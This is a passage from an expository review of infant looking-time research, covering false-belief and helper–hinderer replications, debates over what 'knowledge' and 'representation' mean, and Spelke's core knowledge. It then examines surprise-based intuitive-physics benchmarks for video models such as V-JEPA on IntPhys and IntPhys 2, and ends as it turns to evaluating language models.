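In another experiment, reported in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) replaced the first person with a newcomer who had seen nothing. Adults wouldn't expect the newcomer to share the first person's mistake, because they know that a belief belongs to whoever holds it. But 16-month-olds extended both true and false beliefs to the newcomer. By 9 months, infants don't transfer one person's goals or preferences to another, so they can treat some states of mind as personal.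 They may not yet treat beliefs that way, or their looking times may reflect what they remember about the toy and the boxes rather than what they think anyone believes.

Falck, Brinck and Lindgren (2014), in *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks*, proposed a memory explanation for a related experiment by Ágnes Kovács and colleagues. In that experiment, 7-month-olds watched a cartoon smurf and a ball. The ball rolled behind a barrier and later left the scene. The barrier then came down to reveal nothing. Infants looked longer at the empty space if the smurf had not seen the ball leave. Kovács and colleagues thought the smurf's false belief had influenced the infants' own expectation.

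Falck and colleagues propose that babies take more interest in whatever someone else is watching and so remember it better. If the smurf saw the ball leave, the baby remembers that better, finds the empty space less surprising, and looks away sooner. This also explains why the effect appeared even when the smurf was absent at the end. They concede that their explanation can't account for Onishi and Baillargeon's results by itself, because those infants' expectations depended on which box the woman reached into.

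The crane and newcomer experiments both came from a laboratory that has also reported failures to replicate false-belief findings. Their results make it harder to claim that only Baillargeon and her collaborators find the looking pattern. For these experiments, the best-supported conclusion is that the effect is real but that Onishi and Baillargeon may have misinterpreted it.

### Helpers and hinderers

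Replication problems also affect infant experiments that measure reaching instead of looking. In a well-known 2007 experiment, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character trying to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When the infants were then given a choice between the helper and the hinderer, they tended to reach for the helper. Many people took this as evidence that infants judge others by how they treat third parties.

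ManyBabies 4 repeated the experiment with 567 infants in 37 laboratories and found no preference for helpers. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, which reports the results, concludes that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or develops later. With a sample this large, the result makes a strong preference unlikely. Even if only half the infants had been in the helper-hinderer comparison, the margin of error would have been about 6 percentage points either way.

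ManyBabies 4 measured which character babies reached for, so its result is not direct evidence against looking-time methods. Reaches are easier to code than looks, but not necessarily easier to interpret. A baby who understood what both characters did might still pick one for its colour or because it was nearer the preferred hand. Researchers can balance colours and sides so that such habits don't favour the helper, but strong habits can still hide a preference based on what the characters did. The result therefore counts against a strong, easily observed preference for helpers in this task, but leaves open whether infants notice the difference between helping and hindering.

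## What "knowledge" and "representation" mean in these claims

Psychologists use words like "know" and "represent" in different ways and often leave them undefined. They would therefore still disagree about what infants know even if every disputed experiment replicated and everyone accepted the looking times. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) note that some sceptics doubt that longer looking reflects infants' expectations, while others doubt that infants could have such expectations at all. Better experiments can address the first doubt, but the answer to the second depends partly on what counts as an expectation.

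### Two meanings of "representation"

Suppose a baby watches a screen hide a box. Some of the nerve cells that responded to the box stay active for a few seconds, and this makes the baby look longer when the screen swings through the space where the box stood. One psychologist says the baby represents the hidden box, meaning that something in the baby's brain still carries information about it. Another says it doesn't, meaning that the baby can't bring the box to mind and work out what the screen should do. The two could agree about how long the baby looked and what its nerve cells did, because they are using "represents" in different senses.

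Haith thought that infant researchers slide between these meanings. Sometimes "representation" refers to the coding of information in neural networks, such as a pattern of activity that continues after the object has gone. At other times researchers write as if infants could call up an event from memory and use it to form beliefs and draw inferences. As Allen and Bickhard explain, Haith called these "sensory encoding" and "symbolic representation". Sensory encoding is a very low bar, since even a fetus's nervous system turns incoming energy into signals. He wanted researchers to say which of the two an experiment reveals, and to describe the partial accomplishments in between. (Munakata and colleagues' graded representations are one attempt to do that.)

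The same ambiguity affects descriptions of computer models, because researchers can agree about what a model computes and still disagree about whether it represents anything. Researchers who build dynamic field models, such as Schöner and Thelen's model of the drawbridge experiment, say that patterns of activity in the fields represent information. Allen and Bickhard object that the patterns represent something only to the researcher who interprets them. The psychologist David Moore cites Schöner and Thelen's model as evidence that infants could produce the drawbridge results without any representational knowledge of objects.

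### Detecting something and knowing about it

Allen and Bickhard think the confusion isn't only about vocabulary. They argue that most theories of the mind treat detecting something as the same as knowing about it. A thermostat detects whether a room is above or below a set temperature, but knows nothing about temperature. The number of rings in a tree trunk corresponds to the tree's age, but a person can work out the age from the rings only if they already know how trees grow.

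Another example comes from the psychologist J. Steven Reznick. An infant may get the same rash from several different foods. The infant's body responds to these foods as a category, but the infant has no idea what they have in common. Moore (2013), in *The babies, the representations, and the nativist–empiricist bathwater*, contrasts this with an adult who is allergic to cherries, peaches and plums. She might avoid a nectarine, which she has never eaten, because she knows she reacts to fruits with a single stone.

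If babies look longer at one event than another, they have detected some difference between the two. Allen and Bickhard object that researchers then assume babies know what the difference is about. An adult sees a solid box in the screen's path, so the researcher assumes the baby does too.

Allen and Bickhard argue that a baby's knowledge of the box can't simply be a brain state that corresponds to the box. They compare such a state to Morse code, in which three dots stand for the letter "s" only because people who already know the letter use them that way. If a brain state worked like a code, something in the baby's head would have to know what the code stood for, and that knowledge would itself need explaining.

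On their alternative account, knowing about an object means being able to interact with it competently, which includes anticipating what would happen if one looked at it, grasped it or put it in one's mouth. Children gradually learn that these interactions remain possible when a cloth covers the object but not when someone crushes it. The child's anticipations are about the world because they can turn out to be wrong. A frog flicks its tongue at pebbles as well as flies. On this account, it distinguishes situations in which it can flick its tongue and eat from other situations, without necessarily representing flies.

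If Allen and Bickhard are right, the ability to act is part of knowledge, so a baby who fails to search for a hidden toy is missing some of the knowledge, not just failing to show it. They therefore reject the distinction between competence and performance as a theory of the mind, though they accept that experimenters should control for distractions. Researchers may disagree about whether memory or planning is an obstacle to remove from the task or the ability worth studying.

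Their account doesn't rule out knowledge in the drawbridge experiment as clearly as they suggest. They count visual scanning as a form of interaction. If a baby anticipates seeing the screen stop and it keeps going, the baby has made a mistake about the world, which seems to meet their own condition. That would still leave the question the experimenters were already arguing about, whether the baby anticipated anything or just responded to movement and novelty.

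### Moore's reply

Moore agrees that researchers should say what they mean by "represent". He also agrees that the experiments of Baillargeon, Wynn and Spelke can't support the claim that young infants have full representational knowledge like an adult's. But he doubts that anyone can draw a strict line between detection and knowledge.

Moore's main evidence comes from the brain. Many of the nerve cells active while an animal briefly remembers an object are the sensory cells that responded when the object was in view, so the memory seems to consist partly of keeping their activity going. In Wilder Penfield's studies, stimulating patients' brains made them see, hear, remember or dream. Moore suggests that knowledge may emerge from large numbers of simple detections in a sufficiently complex brain, much as water has properties that a single molecule lacks. He accepts that a thermostat knows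 nothing, but it is far simpler than a brain.

He also asks what difference the distinction makes. When a baby sees a dog, a particular group of cells may fire together, and that activity provides information about the dog whether or not it counts as a symbol. If detection and memory supply the information an animal needs to survive, it may not matter much whether it also has representational knowledge in Allen and Bickhard's sense.

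Shared nerve cells show that the two processes use some of the same machinery, but they could still be different, just as waving and writing are different actions done with the same hand. The distinction also matters for predicting behaviour, because the woman with the fruit allergy can avoid a fruit she has never eaten and the infant with the rash can't.

Moore also objects that if knowledge just is competent interaction, a spinal injury that paralyses someone from the neck down should destroy their knowledge at once, or at least stop them from learning anything new. That seems plainly false. The objection is strong if interaction means moving one's limbs, but weaker if it includes moving one's eyes, since the injured person can still look around and be wrong about what they will see.

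### "Expectation", "surprise" and "preference"

Researchers describe looking times with ordinary words, and readers bring the ordinary meanings with them. Tafreshi, Thompson and Racine (2014), in *An analysis of the conceptual foundations of the infant preferential looking paradigm*, compare how researchers and other people use these words. They think that researchers have a responsibility to stay close to everyday usage. The difference is easy to see in three common terms:

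| Word | What it suggests in everyday use | What it may mean in a looking-time study |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Liking one thing more than another | Looking longer at one display |
| Surprise | A feeling, often visible in the face | Detecting a violation, or merely looking longer |
| Expectation | Having an outcome in mind beforehand | Having a working model of the world that an outcome can contradict, perhaps without predicting the outcome |

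"Surprise" is especially ambiguous, because someone who says that a baby was surprised might mean only that the baby detected a surprising outcome, or also that the baby wanted to explore and explain it. Liu and colleagues describe it as an open question whether infants look longer only for the first reason or for both.

Tafreshi and colleagues conclude that researchers are overzealous in crediting infants with an understanding of belief or with morality on the basis of looking times. These words imply more than "preference" does. A person who believes that a toy is in the green box can usually search there, tell someone else, or change their mind after looking inside. Understanding that another person has this belief normally involves knowing that they can do some of these things. Babies who look longer when a woman reaches into the wrong box have shown very little of this knowledge. Infants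 showed the same pattern of looking when Burnside and colleagues replaced the woman with a toy crane, which suggests that the looking times may not justify the word "belief".

Requiring everyday usage seems too strict, however. Physicists use "work" and "force" in technical senses without much harm. The problem arises when a researcher defines a word narrowly in the experiment but uses it broadly in the conclusion.

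The word "innate" can also mislead. When Spelke asks whether knowledge is innate, she is asking whether it develops without being shaped by encounters with the things it is about. Most people would probably take "innate" to mean present at birth, but knowledge that is innate in Spelke's sense could appear months later through maturation. So neither a failure by newborns nor a success at 4 months settles whether she is right.

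### What Spelke means by core knowledge

Spelke and Susan Carey use "core knowledge" for something between ordinary perception and the knowledge that people can state and use at will. Spelke doesn't claim that infants hold the same opinions about objects as adults do. In Spelke and Carey's account, core systems are largely innate, evolutionarily old and unchanged through life. They are also encapsulated, meaning they work largely independently of whatever else a person knows or believes.

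The system for objects groups what the baby sees into separate bodies and tracks them when they are hidden, following general constraints on how objects move. According to Spelke, 3-month-olds can tell where one object ends and another begins if the objects move differently or are at different distances, but they are less sensitive to the boundary when the objects are still and touching.

In an experiment by Philip Kellman and Spelke, 4-month-olds watched a rod move behind a box that hid its middle. With the box gone, they looked longer at two rod pieces with a gap between them than at one complete rod. They seem to have perceived a single rod, though they had seen only its ends. Newborns showed the opposite preference in a similar experiment, and 2-month-olds showed none. But when researchers made the common motion of the two ends easier to detect, 2-month-olds also perceived one object.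 Spelke concludes that 2-month-olds have a working system for representing partly hidden objects, and that their weak sensitivity to motion had concealed it.

Newborn chicks are easier to study, because their senses are more mature and experimenters can control everything they have seen. Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara kept chicks for two days with a hanging triangle that nothing ever covered, and the chicks became attached to it. When tested, they stayed closer to a triangle with its middle covered than to the same visible parts with no cover. They had never seen one object hide part of another, so they can't have learned from experience how to fill in the hidden part. Spelke considers this ability innate in chicks and leaves open whether it is innate in humans.

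This ability might be better described as perception than as knowledge. An adult sees a rod partly hidden behind a box as whole without thinking about it, and a baby may do the same. Someone who holds this view could accept all of Spelke's evidence and still object to her calling the ability knowledge.

### Justifying a term by its predictions

One defence of a disputed term is that theories that use it make better predictions. Spelke holds that a theory's explanatory value depends on how well it accounts for development and on qualities such as completeness and consistency, not on how much knowledge it attributes to newborns. By this standard, psychologists may talk about unobservable representations if doing so leads to correct predictions that rival theories don't make.

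Spelke describes how talk of representations led to an unusual prediction. On the graded account that Yuko Munakata and her colleagues proposed, the sight of a screen competes with the baby's representation of the toy behind it. Turning off the lights should weaken the representation of the screen and help the baby keep track of the toy, so babies should reach more for a toy hidden by both a screen and darkness than for one hidden by the screen alone.

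Munakata tested 6-month-olds with an object that moved towards them and disappeared for a moment before coming within reach. Either it passed behind a screen, the lights went out, or both happened. The babies didn't reach much in any condition, but they reached least after the screen alone. They reached as much when both happened as after darkness alone. It's hard to see why adding darkness to the screen would increase reaching unless the screen was interfering with some record of the object.

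The result gives a good reason to talk about representations of hidden objects, at least in Haith's neural sense. It is weaker evidence for "knowledge", because the prediction depends on how strong the representations are and how they compete, and doesn't require the baby to understand that objects in general continue to exist. Spelke herself called this an initial test.

Core knowledge is harder to test. If a core system is cut off from deliberate action, its defenders can explain why a 2-year-old searches behind the wrong door even though children look longer at impossible outcomes from infancy. That explanation may be true, but they could explain away almost any failure in the same way. To make the idea testable, they would have to say in advance which behaviours a core system can influence. Their claim that core systems don't change does imply one prediction, which is that adults who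 have no time to think should show some of the same limits as infants.

### The commentary on *What Babies Know*

Spelke set out her case in her 2022 book *What Babies Know*. In a commentary on it, Schmuckler and Adolph criticise her reliance on looking time, arguing that one can't learn what babies know from "rich interpretations based on lean looking-time behaviors".

One of its examples is Kellman and Spelke's experiment with the rod, where looking times alone couldn't explain why babies perceived a single rod. A later eye-tracking study found that babies who had looked at the visible parts of the moving rod then looked longer at the two pieces, while babies who had looked mostly at the box or the background did not. This shows that a group average can combine babies who perceived one rod with babies who didn't, though it doesn't contradict Spelke's conclusion. It also raises the possibility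 that some babies fail because they look in the wrong place.

Their other main example is Gibson's visual cliff, a sheet of safety glass with a surface directly beneath it on one side and a deep drop on the other. In 1960 Gibson concluded that animals and infants innately avoid the deep side. By the 2000s she thought they learn to avoid drops. Kittens reared in the dark had repeatedly walked onto the deep side when first tested in the light. More recent studies found that babies spend most of their time near the edge, whether or not they cross, and that their expressions are neutral or happy. In experiments without glass, babies who had just learned to walk explored the drop and then stepped off the edge, and a researcher caught them.

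A baby who steps over the edge may perceive that the ground is lower on the other side, but hasn't learned which drops its own body can manage. "The baby knows about the drop" could refer to either ability, and measuring how long the baby looks at the drop would not distinguish between them.

The commentary also objects that looking-time experiments rely on group data, so they can't support conclusions about individual infants. Observing more of what babies do would help, but researchers would still have to interpret it. A baby who hesitates at an edge might be judging the drop or just looking around. Schmuckler and Adolph propose combining several behaviours, which works best when the experimenter can vary the height, as with the cliff, and see whether babies adjust to it.

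### A ladder of claims

*Does the Eye Know Calculus?* describes two extremes between which the difficult cases lie. A falling stone obeys a mathematical law but doesn't know it. A cook who follows a memorised recipe does know it. Someone who can state a rule, justify it and apply it at will clearly has knowledge. Babies fall somewhere in between, and a series of more specific claims can take the place of the single question of whether they "know":

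1. The baby discriminates one thing from another.
2. The baby retains information about something it saw earlier.
3. The baby predicts what will happen.
4. The baby generalizes to new cases.
5. The baby uses the information in action.
6. The child gives it as a reason.

Margoni and colleagues describe a collision experiment by Laura Kotovsky and Baillargeon that illustrates this. Before the session, 11-month-olds handled a small, a medium and a large cylinder, which differed in weight. They then watched the medium one roll down a ramp six times and hit a toy bug on wheels, which rolled to the middle of its track. In the test, half of the babies saw the small cylinder hit the bug and half saw the large one. In both cases, the bug rolled to the end of the track.

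The babies looked longer when the small cylinder sent the bug that far. Other babies had first seen the medium cylinder send the bug to the end of the track. They looked equally long at the two test events, perhaps because, for all they knew, any of the cylinders could do that.

| Claim | What the experiment shows | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminates | Babies responded differently to the small and large cylinders | None needed |
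| Retains | The response depended on how far the bug had gone in earlier trials | None needed |
| Predicts | Babies may have predicted the distance, or judged it afterwards | Cover the track after the collision and record where babies look for the bug |
| Generalizes | Babies had not seen the small or large cylinder hit the bug before | Use different objects, and a large cylinder that is lighter than the small one |
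| Uses in action | Not tested | Let babies choose a cylinder to knock a toy within reach |
| Gives as a reason | Not possible at this age | Ask older children why the bug stopped where it did |

The experiment gives good evidence of memory because both groups saw the same test events. A preference for small cylinders or long journeys should have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference.

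The evidence for prediction is weaker, because babies may have judged the distance only after seeing it. Covering the track would make them look for the bug before they saw where it stopped.

Babies in these experiments may also learn during the session what to expect. *Preexisting Knowledge Versus On-Line Learning* describes a way to check this, in an experiment with objects hidden in sand. Some babies first see everyday events and others first see anomalous ones. If babies are using what they already knew, the anomalous event should seem odd whichever they saw first. If they are relying only on what they have just learned, whichever event is new to them should seem odd. In the collision experiment, the early trials taught babies how far the medium cylinder sent the bug, but not how size changes the distance, so they must already have had some idea about size or weight.

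That idea could still be very general. Babies might match small things with small effects, whether or not anything collides. Researchers could help test this with a large, hollow cylinder that weighs less than the small one. If babies have felt the difference in weight and expect heavier objects to push harder, their response should reverse, but if they rely on size, it should not. To check whether contact matters, researchers could also stop the cylinder just short of the bug and have the bug roll away anyway.

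A change in behaviour isn't enough to support the claim about action. Babies in Stahl and Feigenson's experiment preferred to explore an object that had broken a physical rule, while Perez and Feigenson (2022) note that babies who had seen a wall stop an object mostly ignored that object in favour of a new one. But neither group used the rule to achieve anything. A baby who picked the heaviest cylinder to knock a distant toy within reach would be using a physical rule. The experimenter would have to teach the babies to roll the cylinders without showing them which one worked best. Otherwise, the babies could repeat whatever had succeeded before.

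Researchers apply the word "knowledge" at different points on this ladder. Core knowledge requires a system that generalizes across objects, but the baby need not be able to use it freely in action. Allen and Bickhard equate knowledge with competent interaction, so they would want evidence of action. A philosopher who ties knowledge to reasoning may require that the child can combine what it knows with other beliefs and use it for any purpose. It is clearer to report that 11-month-olds remember how far the bug went and respond differently to small and large cylinders than to say that they "understand collisions".

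The claims don't always become true in this order, in development or in adult life. The toddlers Hood and colleagues tested looked longer at impossible outcomes but often searched in the wrong place. An adult can ride a bicycle round a corner without being able to explain how leaning helps, and a student who can recite the explanation may still be unable to ride. Giving a reason is strong evidence of knowledge when the person can also apply it, but a child who can't give one may still know a good deal.

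## Surprise tests for video models

AI researchers have adapted the violation-of-expectation method to test what video models have learned about objects. A model receives part of a video and predicts the next part. The surprise score, which replaces looking time, is the distance between the prediction and what comes next. Researchers run the model on two matched videos, one possible and one impossible, and it passes if the impossible one gets the higher score.

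In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) describe how these tests grew out of infant research. IntPhys, a benchmark by Ronan Riochet and colleagues, uses simple computer-generated scenes in which objects may vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues introduced PLATO, a model that divides a scene into objects and learns from video how they behave. Infant researchers have helped build some of the tests. Baillargeon, for example, co-authored InfLevel, a 2022 benchmark that includes films of real objects.

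### Calculating a surprise score

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, calculate the score at frame t like this:

S(t) = ‖ p(f(V[t, t+C])) − g(V[t, t+C+M]) ‖₁

- V[t, t+C] is the context, the C frames that the model sees first.
- f is an encoder, a neural network that turns those frames into a list of numbers (their representation).
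- p predicts the representation of the next M frames.
- g encodes the video as it really continues. Only the part for the M new frames counts.
- ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. If the model predicts (3, 1) and the outcome is (2, 5), the score is 1 + 4 = 5.

The researchers slide this window along the video and either average the scores or take the largest. The choice can reverse the result. In this invented example, a ball rolls behind a screen, then comes out the other side in the possible video but never reappears in the impossible one.

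| | Window 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Impossible | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 | 8 |

The model passes if the test uses its maximum prediction error, but fails if it uses the average. The missing ball causes one large error, but after that the average falls because an empty scene is easier to predict than a rolling ball. So the score partly measures how hard a video is to predict, whether or not anything impossible happens in it.

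### V-JEPA and the untrained controls

Garrido's group tested V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. During training, V-JEPA gets videos with large blocks hidden. It predicts the encoder's representation of the hidden parts rather than their pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves.

The largest version picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys. It scored 66% on GRASP, which uses simulated scenes to test more physical rules, and 62% on the filmed part of InfLevel. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers had not trained it on any of these benchmarks.

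The researchers also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three did only slightly better than untrained networks. The language models' results aren't directly comparable with the others, because these models produce text and have no surprise score, so the researchers asked them which video was impossible. Gemini declined to choose 10–15% of the time, which counted as an error.

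The untrained networks are the most useful control because their weights are random and they have learned nothing about objects. If they score above 50%, the possible and impossible videos must differ in some way that a network can detect without training. On IntPhys, 20 untrained networks averaged 51.4% for object permanence, while five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA averaged 85.7%. On GRASP's videos about support, the untrained networks averaged 58.4% and the trained ones 98.1%. So the support videos contain some low-level cues, but these can't account for all of V-JEPA's score. V-JEPA did not reliably beat the untrained networks on GRASP's tests of whether objects keep their colour, block each other or move when hit.

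InfLevel's gravity test clearly shows how prediction difficulty can look like knowledge of physics. An early clip shows whether a cup has a bottom, and later an object drops into the cup. V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds at a time, so it can't use the early clip. Garrido and colleagues therefore relabelled the videos as if every cup had a bottom. V-JEPA's accuracy rose, but so did that of the untrained networks. If the object falls through the cup, the model has to predict it bouncing on the table, which is harder than predicting that it stays in the cup, whatever the model has learned about cups. Critics of the drawbridge experiment had raised much the same objection about the screen's larger swing.

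The researchers also chose the length of the context separately for each physical rule, keeping whichever gave the best accuracy. Infants get no such help. But this can't explain the IntPhys result, because V-JEPA did just as well on a private test set with 3,600 videos per rule. For object permanence, the error rates there were:

| | V-JEPA, average score | V-JEPA, maximum score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
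| Choosing within a pair | 0.3% | 4.4% | 12.5% |
| Judging single videos | 38.3% | 19.2% | 24.0% |

For single videos, the error is the chance that a random possible video scores higher than a random impossible one. The average works well within a pair because the two videos share scenery, so its effect on the score cancels out. In the public IntPhys videos, the impossible member of an object-permanence pair scored only about 1.4% higher on average. That is enough to pass a pair, but variation between scenes can easily hide it when the model judges one video at a time. The maximum does better on single videos because it uses only the worst prediction.

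Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. Their result shows that a general learning method can pass IntPhys, but it is weaker evidence about how babies learn intuitive physics. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video, mostly tutorials, scored above 70% on every rule in IntPhys, though it repeated those hours until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video.

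### IntPhys 2

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, built a harder benchmark with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Like IntPhys, it arranges its videos in fours. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path:

| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| No brick in the way | Possible | Impossible |
| Brick in the way | Impossible | Possible |

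Suppose a change of course is always harder to predict. A model that responds only to this will be right when there is no brick and wrong when there is one, so it will score 50%. The design removes any general effect of the outcome, much as Baillargeon's no-box group was meant to. It doesn't remove effects of a particular combination, such as a ball and a brick looking odd in the same place.

The accuracies on the two benchmarks were:

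| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | 70–88%, depending on the rule | 96.4% |

V-JEPA had outscored people on the plain scenes of IntPhys, but it was close to chance on IntPhys 2. The gap between V-JEPA and people on IntPhys 2 is probably wider than it looks, because people judged the videos one at a time while V-JEPA had the easier task of comparing pairs. Cosmos complicates the earlier finding about pixels, because Bordes and colleagues class it as a pixel-predicting model and it still reached 85% on IntPhys.

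The models' scores are also inflated because each is the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. If a model guessed on all 506 pairs in 12 independent runs, its best score would average about 53.6%, almost exactly V-JEPA's score. The real runs weren't independent, so the inflation is probably smaller. V-JEPA 2 does look better than guessing. On a separate set of videos, where each model got only one run, it was right on 97 of 172 pairs. Guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

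A low score can have several causes, as it can with babies. V-JEPA might not have learned that hidden objects persist, or it might have learned this but lose track of an object that stays hidden too long. Small visual differences can also affect the score. Bordes and colleagues made several versions of some scenes that differ only in details such as drifting clouds, and found that models can be very sensitive to differences people don't notice. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

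### Still-image encoders on the same test

Untrained networks can only reveal cues that a random network picks up. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, make a stricter comparison using four encoders trained only on still images, with no video or physics. An encoder turns each frame into a point, so a video becomes a path, and the score measures how irregular that path is. For example, a path with steps of 1, 4 and 1 is less regular than one with steps of 1, 1 and 1. The video with the less regular path counts as the impossible one.

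Each encoder scored between 58.8% and 61.7% on IntPhys 2, slightly above V-JEPA 2. The margins of error are wide enough that the encoders may be no better, and the researchers read the points from different layers of some encoders on different benchmarks, which suggests some tuning. But whether or not the encoders beat V-JEPA 2, they should score about 50% if the four-video design cancelled every low-level cue. A score near 60% on IntPhys 2 is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned any physics.

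Internò and colleagues don't claim that their encoders represent physics. They note that a video played backwards would trace the same path and so get the same score.

They also report a surprisingly high 93.3% for a rule that follows whichever of the four encoders is most confident. Even if all four guessed at random, at least one would be right 94% of the time, so the rule must pick a correct encoder nearly every time there is one. It would be good for another group to reproduce this result before anyone relies on it.

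### Training on what children see

V-JEPA learned mostly from videos that adults made for other adults. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether a model would learn more from a child's own view. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2.

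The other models did little better. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours, scored 52%. A pixel-predicting model trained on SAYCam scored 53%, and the V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough. They suggest that children may also learn from moving around and seeing what their own actions do.

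That may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because every model scored too close to chance to tell whether one kind of training was better than another. The children's video was also a small sample, at 472 hours. A child awake for ten hours a day would see that much in under seven weeks.

The amount of training differed too. Xu and Cai estimate that the SAYCam model processed about 467,000 clips, while the large V-JEPA model processed about 276 million, nearly 600 times as many. Their own model, trained on BabyView, another collection of head-camera video from young children, reached only the mid-50s on the original IntPhys. But it had also processed only about a hundredth as many clips as the large V-JEPA. A fairer comparison would give models of the same size the same amount of training on children's video and on tutorials, then test them on IntPhys, where there is room for a difference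 to appear.

### Colour changes and teleported objects

Kunin and colleagues separated perceptual novelty from violation in infant studies. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tried a similar separation with a small model that learns to predict how simulated scenes respond to actions. They tested it in three settings: a dot moving between two rooms, a disc pushing a T-shaped block, and a robot arm moving a cube. Partway through, an object either changed colour or jumped to a random place.

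Surprise rose sharply after the jump in all three settings. It rose less after the colour change, and that increase was not significant. Maes and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. A rival model, PLDM, reacted to both kinds of change in the first two settings, but did not react consistently to either in the third.

This result has at least two possible low-level explanations. The jump may have altered the picture more than the colour change did. Maes and colleagues don't describe matching the two changes for size, and in the block-pushing task the jump moved both the disc and the block, while only the block changed colour. The jump would also surprise a model that had learned only that things tend to stay near where they were a moment ago, which is a much simpler rule than one about objects. The weak response to colour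 is ambiguous as well. If colours never changed during training, the encoder may have learned little about them, and a model that doesn't register colour can't show surprise when it changes.

It's also debatable whether a sudden change of colour is merely visual. Garrido and colleagues count it as a physical violation, since real objects don't change colour by themselves, so the same event is a violation in one study and the control in another. A better control would be a visually striking but physically ordinary event, such as a lamp coming on, that changes the image as much as the jump does.

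### Where in the picture the surprise arises

Most of these tests average the prediction error over the whole picture, so a model could pass because of errors far from the impossible event. Xu and Cai checked this by marking the patches of the picture where the object differs between the possible and impossible videos, from the moment it first differs. They then compared the two videos' prediction errors in those patches only. They used the test videos that Piloto and colleagues had made for PLATO, and for an early version of the BabyView model the results on 150 pairs were:

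| | Marked patches right | Marked patches wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture right | 47 | 19 |
| Whole picture wrong | 24 | 60 |

The two methods disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. But this version of the model was right on only 44% of pairs when scored on the whole picture and 47% when scored on the marked patches. It did no better than guessing, and two unrelated guesses would disagree half the time. The disagreement rate is therefore weak evidence about models that succeed.

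On videos in which objects jump from place to place, the SAYCam model scored about 80% when judged on the whole picture but only 54% when judged on the marked patches, so much of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. The large V-JEPA model's score rose from about 68% on the whole picture to 73% on the patches. With 150 pairs spread over five physical rules, each percentage may rest on only about 30 pairs, so these differences need to be checked on more pairs.

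Error outside the marked patches may still be relevant, though. The two videos are supposed to be identical apart from the violation, so something about the violation, perhaps a shadow, must cause the difference in error. V-JEPA's encoder also combines information from across the picture, so a vanished ball can affect the representation of patches it never touched. If a model succeeds only when error is measured over the whole picture, that is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove the model missed the event.

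In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models made larger errors on the possible video, right where the objects differed. Xu and Cai suggest that the moving object in the possible video may have been harder to predict than its absence in the impossible one, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, looking in the correct place doesn't remove the problem of prediction difficulty. (Infant researchers have also found that it matters where the response occurs. Yeung and colleagues reported in 2016 that where babies look can reveal a reaction to an unexpected event that their total looking time misses.)

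### How a surprise score differs from a long look

Researchers calculate a surprise score directly from the model's predictions rather than inferring surprise from behaviour, so boredom, fussing and blank staring can't distort it. If the model's weights stay fixed and each video starts afresh, earlier videos can't affect the result, which removes the dispute over habituation. Researchers can also test the model on thousands of pairs of videos and compare it with an untrained copy, a comparison that isn't possible with infants.

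This removes the steps about attention in the chain of inferences from looking to knowledge, and it makes the step to expectation much shorter because the model makes a prediction. The last step, from expectation to knowledge, remains. Su and colleagues state the usual assumption that if a model's predictions capture physical principles, possible videos should get lower scores than impossible ones. Researchers use the test to reason in the other direction, from lower scores to physical principles. That works only if a model without those principles would be unlikely to get the same scores, and the results from still-image encoders show that on IntPhys 2 this isn't so unlikely.

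Novelty is also a problem for these tests, because a model may make larger errors on anything unlike its training videos, and impossible events are almost always unlike them. V-JEPA could have learned a general rule that objects persist, or only how things usually look a second later in familiar kinds of scene. Its fall from 98% to 54% fits the second explanation, but its short memory could also have caused the fall.

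We can learn more by testing whether a model can use its predictions. LeWorldModel can plan by predicting the results of many possible actions and choosing those that should bring it closest to a goal. In the block-pushing task, it succeeded 96% of the time and PLDM 78%. But PLDM planned better in the two-room task, even though its surprise rose for a harmless change of colour as well as for a jump. A model can evidently be more selective in its surprise and still make less useful predictions.

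## Inferring what language models can do from their behaviour

Language models can answer questions in words, so researchers mostly test them with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a score. A right answer is still only behaviour, so inferring "it can reason abstractly" from "it solved 88% of the puzzles" takes a linking hypothesis, just as inferring knowledge from a long look does. Some psychologists and computer scientists think AI researchers should check that inference with the kinds of controls that infant and animal researchers use.

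### The case for borrowing controls

Michael Frank, one of the psychologists who proposed the RANCH model of infants' looking, argued in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023) that methods from developmental psychology can help reveal which abstractions underlie the models' behaviour. In *Position*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for methods from animal research.

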